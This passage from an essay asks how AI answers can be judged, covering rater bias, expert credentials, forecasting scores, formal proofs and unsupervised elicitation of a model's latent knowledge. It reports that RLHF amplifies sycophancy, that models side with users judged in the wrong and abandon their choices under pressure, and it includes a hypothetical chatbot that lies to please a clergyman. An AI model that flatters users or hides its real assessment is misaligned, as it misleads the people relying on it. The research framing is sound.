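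Even a modest preference can have a large effect after training. Developers often assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When the two replies in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. If agreeableness alone explained these choices, it would add $\ln(35.5/24.9)$, or about 0.35, to a reply's reward. A model that always gave the reply with the highest reward would then choose the agreeable one every time the two were otherwise equal, rather than 59% of the time. Low-temperature sampling similarly turns a small lead into a consistent choice.

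Real training is less extreme, and agreeable replies may be better in other ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among a model's highest-reward answers, and traces this to a bias in the raters' choices.

These studies also needed judges, because agreeing with someone is a fault only if they are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a model to judge whether each user's claim was valid. To check the model's grading, three of the researchers labelled 299 examples, and the model matched their majority verdict on 92%. Cheng and colleagues relied on the Reddit forum's verdicts for the quarrels in their vignettes.

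Raters' choices also may not reflect settled preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI replies and explain their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and many defended the reply they had rejected. This suggests that many of the choices were weakly held, although some people may have noticed a swap without saying so. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

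Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that developers should find out whether ratings express real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

Higher pay and more checking may not be enough. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people correcting AI-suggested labels, bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction. Developers who look for disagreement between raters would miss this bias, because the raters would agree.

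Replacing raters with models brings a different problem, because models often give up their choices under pressure. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected, nine nearly always objected. But when Wu correctly stated their choice and then pressed them to change it, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

### Credentialed experts

Experts are the natural choice for questions that most people can't answer. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone with many more true beliefs about a subject than most people, and the skill to work out answers to new questions about it. When experts disagree, a layperson can't use that definition to choose between them, because only someone who knew the subject could check their beliefs. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use instead:

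1. The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What people who assess experts think of them, including their degrees and other credentials.
4. Signs that an expert has an interest or bias.
5. The experts' past records.

Stomach ulcers show how these work when a whole field is mistaken. In the early 1980s, most specialists blamed ulcers on acid and stress. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors in Australia, argued that a bacterium was an important cause. They were right, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Could a patient in 1984 have known whom to believe?

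The arguments wouldn't have helped laypeople much, because both sides had answers. Goldman suggests that people who can't check the technical claims can still notice if one expert has an answer to everything and the other doesn't. In this case, specialists objected that bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid, and Marshall and Warren had found bacteria that did. Levy (2024) adds in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a well-prepared debater can outshine a real expert.

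Counting experts would have favoured the specialists. Goldman shows when an extra expert's agreement is worth something. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis $H$, and then expert Y does too. Together, they multiply the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ stand for each expert's believing it. If X believes 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, the first fraction is 4. If Y would repeat X's opinion 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the second fraction is 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. If Y checks X's reasoning, and would agree 90% of the time when X is right but only 45% of the time when X is wrong, the second fraction is 2 and the odds rise eightfold.

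Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's general principle about followers, arguing that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers choose whom to follow, and if a thousand people chose carefully, that is some evidence that their leader is good. Levy raises the practical difficulty that scientists have to rely on one another all the time. A patient who learned that most ulcer specialists had taken the acid theory from their teachers wouldn't have known whether this was a warning sign or normal in medicine.

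Credentials would have pointed the wrong way as well, because the people who awarded them believed the acid theory.

The experts' interests gave laypeople a weak reason to side with Marshall and Warren, who were right. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In 1984, companies were making a lot of money from acid-reducing drugs. But many specialists sincerely believed what they had learned at medical school, and Marshall and Warren had reputations to gain. Goldman concedes that laypeople struggle to detect a bias that affects a whole field.

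The specialists also had a good record at first, since acid-reducing drugs do heal ulcers. But the ulcers often came back. Later trials found that they rarely returned once antibiotics had killed the bacteria. Patients can tell whether they are ill again without knowing microbiology, so this is the kind of evidence Goldman considers most useful to laypeople. It would have led them to the right answer, but only after several years.

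Ulcers are an unusual case, though. If someone else in 1984 had blamed them on tight belts, counting experts or checking credentials would have immediately shown that the claim was probably wrong. Goldman's evidence works well only when a field is mostly right, and a layperson usually can't tell in advance whether it is.

Levy thinks it fails in most lasting disputes. Both sides can usually point to people with impressive credentials and accuse the other of bias. Laypeople then judge these claims by the institutions they already trust, so whether they reach good conclusions depends on whether those institutions are good. Levy recommends improving the trust people start with instead of looking for better tests, because people need some good sources before they can sort the rest, as in Chisholm's example of sorting apples.

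Mizrahi objects more broadly, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. That is a reason to check experts' judgement when the evidence is unclear, but they still know more about their subject than other people do. For example, a pharmacist may be as overconfident as her customers and still know the correct doses of many more drugs.

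### People with a record of correct predictions

A good record of predictions is evidence of expertise, and this evidence doesn't depend on what other experts think. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people today could say whether it will happen, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it does. If an astronomer repeatedly gets such predictions right, a layperson who knows no astronomy can infer that the astronomer has expertise.

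For forecasts given as probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability a forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In tests described in the online essay *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a crowd of human forecasters scored 0.15, while the models scored between 0.20 and 0.27. Some of the models would therefore have done better by saying 50% every time. (Newer models may well be better at this.)

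A perfect record can still be luck. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, on average about one of them will get all ten right, and we are likely to hear about that person. Luck is a less plausible explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right drug out of thousands.

Skill on one subject may not carry over to another. The essay compared ways of instructing models and found no correlation between the accuracy of the event forecasts and the accuracy of the academic reviews that each produced. Many questions also never get a clear result, or get one too late. A historian can't settle why Rome fell by waiting for an outcome, and someone deciding whether to have an operation has to choose before the trial of the alternative has finished.

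### People as they would judge after reflection

All these judges make mistakes because they lack information, time or impartiality. Some philosophers have therefore proposed relying on what people would think without those limits.

Roderick Firth, an American philosopher, gave the best-known version of the ideal observer theory in 1952. He held that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everything involved, has no personal stake or strong emotions, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a related proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, acting where those wishes would agree.

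Both proposals were about values, but we can ask whether they would help with answer keys generally. On factual questions, an ideal judge would always be right but would hardly help us. Someone who knew all the facts would know whether a bacterium causes ulcers, but to predict their verdict, we would first have to find out whether it does.

The idea of an idealised judge adds more for questions of value, because knowing all the facts may not settle them. But someone has to specify the idealisation. They must decide whether the ideal observer of a quarrel feels each person's anger or only knows about it, and whether reflection means reading philosophy alone, arguing with friends or living in another country for a year. These choices could lead the same person to different views, and we would need another judge to say which was best.

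Reflection may also change a preference instead of revealing it, because people can move towards whatever view they have just defended. Wu describes earlier experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, then asked them to explain the altered answers. The participants' voting intentions then moved towards those answers.

People may also never come to agree. Two people could know everything about how farms treat pigs and still disagree about whether to eat pork, because one cares more about animals. Firth's conditions don't obviously rule this out. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for it by relying on agreement, but an answer key built that way would have gaps wherever people still disagreed, and nobody knows how large they would be.

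A modest version can still improve ratings. After someone rates advice about a quarrel, a developer could show them the other person's side and ask them to rate the advice again. If many people changed their minds, the first ratings would be a poor guide to what they value in advice. The second ratings would still come from ordinary people with limited time.

### What a chatbot should have said in 1543

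*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* includes a thought experiment that brings these difficulties together. It is 1543, and Copernicus has just published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. Someone asks LatGPT, an imaginary chatbot trained on huge amounts of church text, whether he is right. The essay gives three possible responses:

- LatGPT thinks Copernicus is probably right, but says he is wrong because the user is a clergyman who might get angry.
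- LatGPT believes he is wrong because he contradicts the Pope, and says so.
- LatGPT reasons that astronomical data is a better guide than the Pope and that the new theory explains past data better. It says that Copernicus might be right, depending on how well his theory predicts future observations.

The essay calls the first dishonest, the second honest but not truth-seeking, and the third both honest and truth-seeking. A truth-seeking model, in this sense, can use reasoning to challenge beliefs it picked up in training. According to the essay, a model shouldn't do this indiscriminately, but it is hard to say when it should without already having a definition of truth.

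The example simplifies the history. The Church took no formal action against Copernicus's theory until 1616, and he dedicated his book to the Pope. More importantly, the theory predicted the positions of the planets only about as well as the old one. It explained more neatly why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, but it also implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, and nobody observed this until the 1830s. A well-informed chatbot in 1543 should have been quite unsure whether the theory was true.

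The table shows roughly what LatGPT would have said under different rules, and which mistakes each rule would also allow.

| Rule | Answer in 1543 | Mistakes the rule would also allow |
|---|---|---|
| Say what most people believe | The Earth stands still | Any popular misconception |
| Say what the user will rate highly | Whatever the user already thinks | Any crank's theory, when the crank is the user |
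| Say what most qualified astronomers believe | The Earth stands still | Mistakes that the whole field shares |
| Follow whoever has predicted best | Too close to call | Theories with a run of lucky predictions |
| Say what fully informed people would believe | The Earth moves, if anyone could apply the rule | Anything its supporters expect informed people to accept |
| Judge the evidence directly | The Earth might move | Theories that look convincing to a non-expert |

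Judging the evidence directly works best of the rules LatGPT could have followed, but cranks recommend it too, and many of them say the authorities are ignoring the data. Levy notes that opponents of climate science accuse its supporters of groupthink, and that the opponents' allies included Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Impressive credentials and a complaint about orthodoxy therefore don't distinguish Copernicus, who was right, from Seitz, who was wrong.

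Suppose one in every 1,000 people who reject an expert consensus is right, and a model finds the arguments of 90% of the correct dissenters convincing, but those of only 5% of the others. Among 1,000 dissenters, it would be convinced by about 0.9 who are right and 50 who are wrong. If it believed everyone it found convincing, it would therefore be wrong about 98% of the time, even though it was quite good at judging arguments.

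Now suppose the dissenters also make a risky prediction, which comes true for 90% of those who are right and 1% of those who are wrong. The chance that a dissenter who passes both tests is right rises to about 62%. These figures are invented, but they show why LatGPT's third response is better than simply siding with Copernicus. The response leaves the question open and names an observation that would help to settle it. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which was impossible in the old system. This didn't prove Copernicus right, because Venus would have had the same phases in Tycho Brahe's rival system, where the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled the Earth.

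A model can therefore give the experts' answer as the most likely one, along with a confidence level and the evidence that would change that answer. A follower of Copernicus in 1543 would have found this timid, but it would also have kept LatGPT from endorsing most of the other new theories of the heavens.

### Moral experts

No instrument could show whether it is wrong to lie to a dying friend. The philosopher Michael DePaul has stated a moral version of the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it as two questions: which of our actions are right, and what are the criteria of right action?

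On Goldman's account of expertise, someone could be a moral expert in two senses. In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and arguments on a subject and what other specialists think of them. Many moral philosophers are clearly experts in this sense. In the strong sense, an expert also has many more true beliefs about the main questions. Moral experts of this kind can exist only if some moral answers are better than others and some people are much better at finding them.

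Laypeople would have trouble identifying moral experts. Moral philosophers disagree about basic questions, so counting how many hold each view often gives no clear answer. Their degrees show that they can analyse arguments, but not that their conclusions are right. Conflicts of interest are easier to check, such as whether someone who defends a practice profits from it. Arguments are also more useful here than in the ulcer case, because a layperson can often judge the premises of a moral argument without special training.

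We could choose judges by their past records, but it is hard to score those records without relying on today's moral views. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in the 1780s against punishing sex between men, a position most people in Britain now accept. That seems to count in his favour, but most people in 1800 would have scored the same argument as a mistake. A particularist can reply that some moral truths, such as the wrongness of slavery, are as certain as anything we could use to test them. We could then look for people who recognised those truths early. This would give us some evidence about whose judgement to trust, but it would also favour people who share whatever moral mistakes we are making now.

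Ordinary people are the main alternative. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts whose writers the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writers in 51% of cases. Treating this as a fault means accepting the forum as a moral judge. There is a good case for doing so here, because its members had heard only the writer's side and still judged against the writer. But Cheng and colleagues caution that these verdicts probably reflect American norms. A forum in another country might disagree about whether an adult son owes his parents money, for example.

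Even if we could find a moral expert, it isn't clear that deferring to one would be enough. Suppose a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his taxes, and an expert tells her to report him. A pill prescribed by her doctor works whether or not she understands why. But if she reports her brother only because the expert said so, she may have done the right thing without being able to explain to him why it was right, or to tell whether the same advice applies when her sister does something similar.

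An expert could instead act as an adviser, pointing out considerations the woman has missed and leaving the decision to her. A chatbot could do the same, and developers could ask people to check whether it had described the arguments fairly. Those people wouldn't need to agree on the right verdict first, but they would still have to decide which arguments deserved a mention. If the woman's brother had stolen from a charity instead, few of them would want the chatbot to present the case for keeping quiet as equal to the case for speaking up.

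## Checking answers without relying on anyone's verdict

The public, paid raters and experts can all share a mistake, and so can a model that has learned from them. Some researchers have therefore tried to check answers without relying on anyone's judgement. One approach is to compare answers with evidence other than testimony, such as a measurement or the output of a program. Another is to look for answers that fit together, in the hope that true answers fit together better than false ones.

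### Checks that can go against everyone

Weighing the ox at Galton's competition could have shown that all 787 entrants were wrong, which neither a vote among them nor a panel of farmers could have done. Scales can be faulty, but anyone who suspects them can weigh the ox again on another set, whose reading doesn't depend on the first.

Running a program is a similar check, because the computer produces the same output whatever people expected. Someone still has to decide what to test, though. If the only test of a sorting program is whether its output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

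### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strictest checks of this kind. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that we can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, they are

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

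There is a fast way to calculate the determinant of a large table. The conjecture is that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent, in the sense that the number of additions and multiplications grows faster than any fixed power of the table's width $n$. According to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number is at least

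$$e^{c(\ln n)^{4/3}}$$

for some positive constant $c$. A fixed power $n^k$ equals $e^{k\ln n}$, and $(\ln n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows any multiple of $\ln n$, so this is enough to prove the conjecture. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is also enough.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many mathematicians believe it. Aaronson says this check certifies a proof well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

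Formal verification can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean code ran to 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take about 200 days.

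People still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they meant. In Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 + 5 = 5. The proof is correct under Lean's definition, but it would mislead a reader who expected ordinary subtraction.

Some slips of this kind would be noticed because every attempted proof would fail. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, adding is the same as subtracting, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. If the formal version of VP ≠ VNP had included those systems, it would have been false, and Lean would have rejected every attempt to prove it. A slip that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof. For example, if the definition of a calculation accidentally left out multiplication, it would be simple to prove that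 no short calculation gives the permanent. To rule out such slips, a mathematician has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, but not the millions of lines of proof.

Aaronson expects people who deny that AI could solve such problems to point to unused code, or to small differences between the Lean version and the written paper, as objections. Unused code doesn't affect whether a theorem is true. If the paper skips a step that the Lean version fills in, the paper needs correcting but the theorem still holds. A difference in the statement of the theorem would matter, and noticing one requires understanding the subject.

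A proof also doesn't settle how likely related conjectures are, and Lean can't check whether people adjust their estimates correctly. The best known of these conjectures is P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Aaronson had put its probability at 97%. He lowered this to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

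Many AI results still depend on human readers to check them. In the same week, three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had carefully verified the argument before simplifying it. Anyone who hasn't checked the argument is relying on their judgement.

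### A mistaken recollection

An AI model can also find an answer when the available testimony suggests a different one. Phones and websites use a standard called ECDSA to confirm that a message comes from the right sender. The standard includes a set of mathematical curves, and each curve depends on a 20-byte number called a seed. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and the standard using them came out in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had deliberately picked seeds that gave weak curves it could break.

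According to the best available account, Jerry Solinas, who worked for the agency, made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgot the exact words. He died in 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the original sentence, and people tried to recover it the way they would crack an old password.

An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the joke sentence, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The model worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The story about the sentence had been on the web for years, so it was probably in Claude's training data.

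Readers can check this without trusting Claude. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), Valsorda describes rewriting the procedure as a separate program and getting the same seeds. Six starting times produce ten published seeds. The P-256 seed, for example, is the 1,842nd seed the generator produces when started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

The match can't reasonably be a coincidence. Starting the generator at every second of 1997 and 1998 and taking the first 10,000 seeds each time would give about $6 \times 10^{11}$ seeds. There are $2^{160}$ possible seeds, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$, so the chance that a particular published seed would be among them by luck is less than one in $10^{36}$. A short program was enough to show that the recollection was wrong, though it had seemed good evidence because it concerned someone who was there and had no obvious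 reason to lie about a joke.

The procedure produces 21 valid seeds at those six starting times, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why only ten were published. The program also doesn't directly show that the agency was innocent, since someone could have chosen the starting time on purpose. But even if the agency could have chosen any second in those two years, and with a generous allowance for the unexplained gaps, it would have had only about a billion seeds to choose from. The most worrying technique that cryptographers had proposed needed about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely rules out that technique. His conclusion relies on cryptographers' knowledge of how someone might attack a curve, but it is much easier to assess than a recollection.

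In both cases, the answers were hard to find and easy to check. That combination is common in mathematics and cryptography, but a model's account of why Rome fell cannot be checked by running a program.

### Forecasts that events can score

Forecasts are less convenient because the check arrives late, but they cover a wider range of subjects. The Brier score, which penalises squared error, also rewards forecasters for reporting what they really think. If a forecaster believes an event has probability $p$ but reports $q$, their expected penalty is

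$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting $q = p$. Someone who is 70% sure of rain expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

In Douven's comparison, a prediction market still beat the models, though newer models may have narrowed the gap. Forecasts can be checked against events, but people have to write the questions and interpret the outcomes. If two countries stop fighting without signing anything, for example, someone has to decide whether that counts as a ceasefire.

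### Looking for truth inside a model

When no outside check is available, another option is to look for answers that agree with one another. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for this kind of agreement in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. A model that has learned to imitate people may write something false while representing internally that it is false. Burns and colleagues hoped to find that representation without telling their program which answers were true.

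Their starting point was that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method, called Contrast-Consistent Search, works like this:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Feed both versions to the model and record its internal activity for each, which is a long list of numbers.
3. Do this for many questions. Subtract the average activity of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself.
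4. Search for a weighted sum of these numbers that, converted to a probability, behaves as the probability of truth should.

If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ the one for the "No" version, the search minimises the average of

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities close to one half, since without it the search could assign one half to every statement.

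| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The top and bottom rows get the same penalty although they give opposite answers. The method can therefore sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. For their tests, Burns and colleagues used the answer key to choose whichever labelling scored better. They also suggest a way to identify the true group without a key, using statements of the form "A and B".

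The method was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over ten sets of questions and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their tendency to favour one answer, gave 67.2%, and a similar search that used the correct labels reached 83.7%. Starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% when it answered directly, but the method still reached 83.8%, so the prompt had changed what the model wrote without removing the information from its internal activity.

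But other properties besides truth also reverse between a statement and its negation. If a prompt mentions that a professor thinks the answer is yes, then "Yes" agrees with the professor and "No" doesn't. A search that measured agreement with the professor would satisfy both terms of the formula perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method sometimes finds features like this.

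### Internal Coherence Maximization

A later method asks for more than agreement between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a whole set of examples, then trained the model on its own labels. They call the search for those labels Internal Coherence Maximization. For a set of labelled examples $D$, in which example $x_i$ has label $y_i$, the search tries to maximise

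$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)-I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest. $I(D)$ counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The contradictions must be simple enough for a program to recognise, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both being marked true. Without $I(D)$, the search could make every label predictable by marking everything true, which nearly always happened on one of the tasks.

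Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely after seeing the others. The search may also pick an example it has already labelled, so it can correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the best.
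4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, the search accepts a change that lowers $U$ by 5 with a probability of about 61% at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth.

Wen and colleagues compared models trained on these labels with models trained on outside labels. The outside labels came from the test's answer key in the first three rows and from ordinary annotators, one per example, in the last row.

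| Task | Outside labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer a misconception? (*TruthfulQA*) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The figures are the share of test examples on which the trained model agreed with the answer key. For the last task, the key was a majority vote among four people, so the model's own labels predicted that vote better than one person's labels did.

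The blog posts are the clearest case of a model beating people. Wen and colleagues chose the task of guessing authors' gender because they expected models to be much better at it than humans, not because they wanted a model for that purpose. Five human annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, a figure that could easily be off by about five points but is still far below the model's 80%. Their labels were also perfectly consistent, in that nobody said both that a man had written A rather than B and the reverse. On another 48 pairs, their labels were equally consistent but right only 54% of the time. The answer key came from the bloggers' own reports of their gender, so even this result relies on testimony, though about something people seldom get wrong.

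The method also worked at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using human labels and the other using the model's own labels. Their average scores were about the same, but the second version did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another model, which Anthropic had trained to rate answers, did the scoring, so this comparison also relied on a judge.

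High scores on public tests could partly reflect memory. Wen and colleagues ran most of their tests on Meta's Llama 3 models and couldn't inspect their training text, which may have included discussions of the same questions. They reply that the examples used for the chatbot certainly weren't in Claude's pretraining text.

They also designed a task that the method was bound to fail. They counted a poem as good if it contained the word "sun", then asked for the better of two poems without mentioning this rule. The method did no better than chance. It can only find concepts that the model already associates with the question, so it can't discover a particular person's unstated preference.

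### Where these methods go wrong

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that *TruthfulQA* and the school maths problems are unusually favourable conditions. One of them, Fabien Roger, also helped to develop Internal Coherence Maximization. They tested a range of methods, including Contrast-Consistent Search, but replaced Internal Coherence Maximization with a less computationally demanding procedure that earlier work had found to be about as accurate. In that procedure, the model labels the examples, then relabels them several times using its own labels as a guide. The results are therefore indirect evidence about Internal Coherence Maximization itself.

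In one test, a prompt gave two solutions to a maths problem, only one of them correct, and added a professor's opinion about the answer. The professor agreed with a randomly chosen solution, so the opinion gave no information about which was correct. It still lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods picked up whatever was most prominent to the model, and the professor's opinion had a larger effect than punctuation because it was more prominent.

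Political statements gave a more worrying result. Canavan and colleagues used comments that a fact-checking website had rated, and asked whether each one was factually correct. The labels from nearly every method matched the comments' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the researchers asked about political leaning instead, every method labelled it as intended. Someone who checked only whether the labels were consistent with each other might not have noticed that they matched politics better than accuracy. The model was fairly small, with 8 billion parameters, and may have lacked the information needed to judge the accuracy of many comments, which would have made their political leaning easier to detect.

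The methods also had trouble when nearly all the examples were of one kind, which is normal in security work because most commands people run on a computer are harmless. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method rated a malicious sequence of commands as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. They also tried a much simpler approach, which was to train a small program on labelled comparisons of which number is larger and apply it unchanged to the commands. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on the smaller one. But on maths problems, some methods worked as well or better when all the training examples were wrong.

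A further test mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no agreed factual answer, such as that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics. Canavan and colleagues calculated what share of the spread in a method's scores came from the maths. This would be close to 100% for a good method and 50% for one that was equally confident about both. Every method without access to the correct labels stayed below 60%, including some that were good at the maths, so these methods marked political claims true or false about as confidently as maths solutions.

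Combining several methods, or adding a few easy questions with known answers, helped in some of these tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues could measure the failures only because they had answer keys, so the problem of the criterion remains. They warn that where nobody has an answer key, as when a company wants to catch an AI breaking the law in ways humans wouldn't notice, a method could fail without anyone knowing until the damage was done.

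### Coherent and false

Philosophers have long argued that a set of beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still be false. In 1907, Bertrand Russell gave the example of the false claim that Bishop Stubbs, a respectable historian, had been hanged for murder. With enough imagination, someone could write a consistent history of England that included the hanging. A detective novel is usually more consistent than the real witness statements in a murder case.

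The usual reply is that coherence is good evidence when it comes from independent witnesses. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946 that if several unreliable people separately tell the same detailed story, it is probably true. Suppose two people saw a car drive away from a robbery, and each tries to remember the three digits on its number plate. Each is right only 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the 999 wrong numbers at random. The chance that both are right is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The chance that both give the same wrong number is

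$$\frac{0.7^2}{999}\approx 0.0005$$

If the two witnesses agree, they are right about 99.5% of the time. If the second simply repeated the first, they would always agree but be right only 30% of the time.

Internal Coherence Maximization falls between one person telling a consistent story and two witnesses giving the same number. All of its labels come from one model, so their agreement is more like the first case. But the model learned from millions of people, some of whom found things out separately. Its labels could fit together because many writers were describing the same world, or because they had all learned the same doctrine.

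Doctrines can have an advantage here, because a few principles often generate the whole of a doctrine. Medieval medicine divided foods and illnesses into hot, cold, wet and dry, and treated cold illnesses with hot remedies. Imagine 1,000 claims about which food helps with which illness. Once a model has seen a few hundred labels that follow the doctrine, it can predict the rest easily, say with an average probability of 0.9. Which foods really help follows no such neat pattern, so the model might give the true labels a probability of only 0.8. Ignoring $\alpha$, which is the same for both, the two sets of labels score

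$$1000\ln 0.9\approx -105 \qquad 1000\ln 0.8\approx -223$$

The doctrine wins easily, as long as neither set contains contradictions. The same could happen with a modern ideology, since its supporters' opinions on taxes and guns easily predict each other. Training doesn't reliably remove such patterns beforehand, since Krestnikov's small models showed no general preference for the truth over a consistent false rule.

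The result on *TruthfulQA* is evidence on the other side. The method got about 91% of the answers right on this test of popular misconceptions. The model was asked whether each claim was true, and today's models are trained on a lot of text that uses the word "true" to reject those misconceptions. LatGPT, the imaginary chatbot of 1543, was trained on almost no text that rejected a motionless Earth. If its developers had searched for its most coherent view of the heavens, they would probably have found an orderly account in which the Sun goes round the Earth.

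### Peer prediction

Agreement between independent people can also be a basis for paying or ranking experts when nobody knows the answers. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a method for this called peer prediction. It uses one expert's answer to predict another's, then scores the first expert by how accurate that prediction was.

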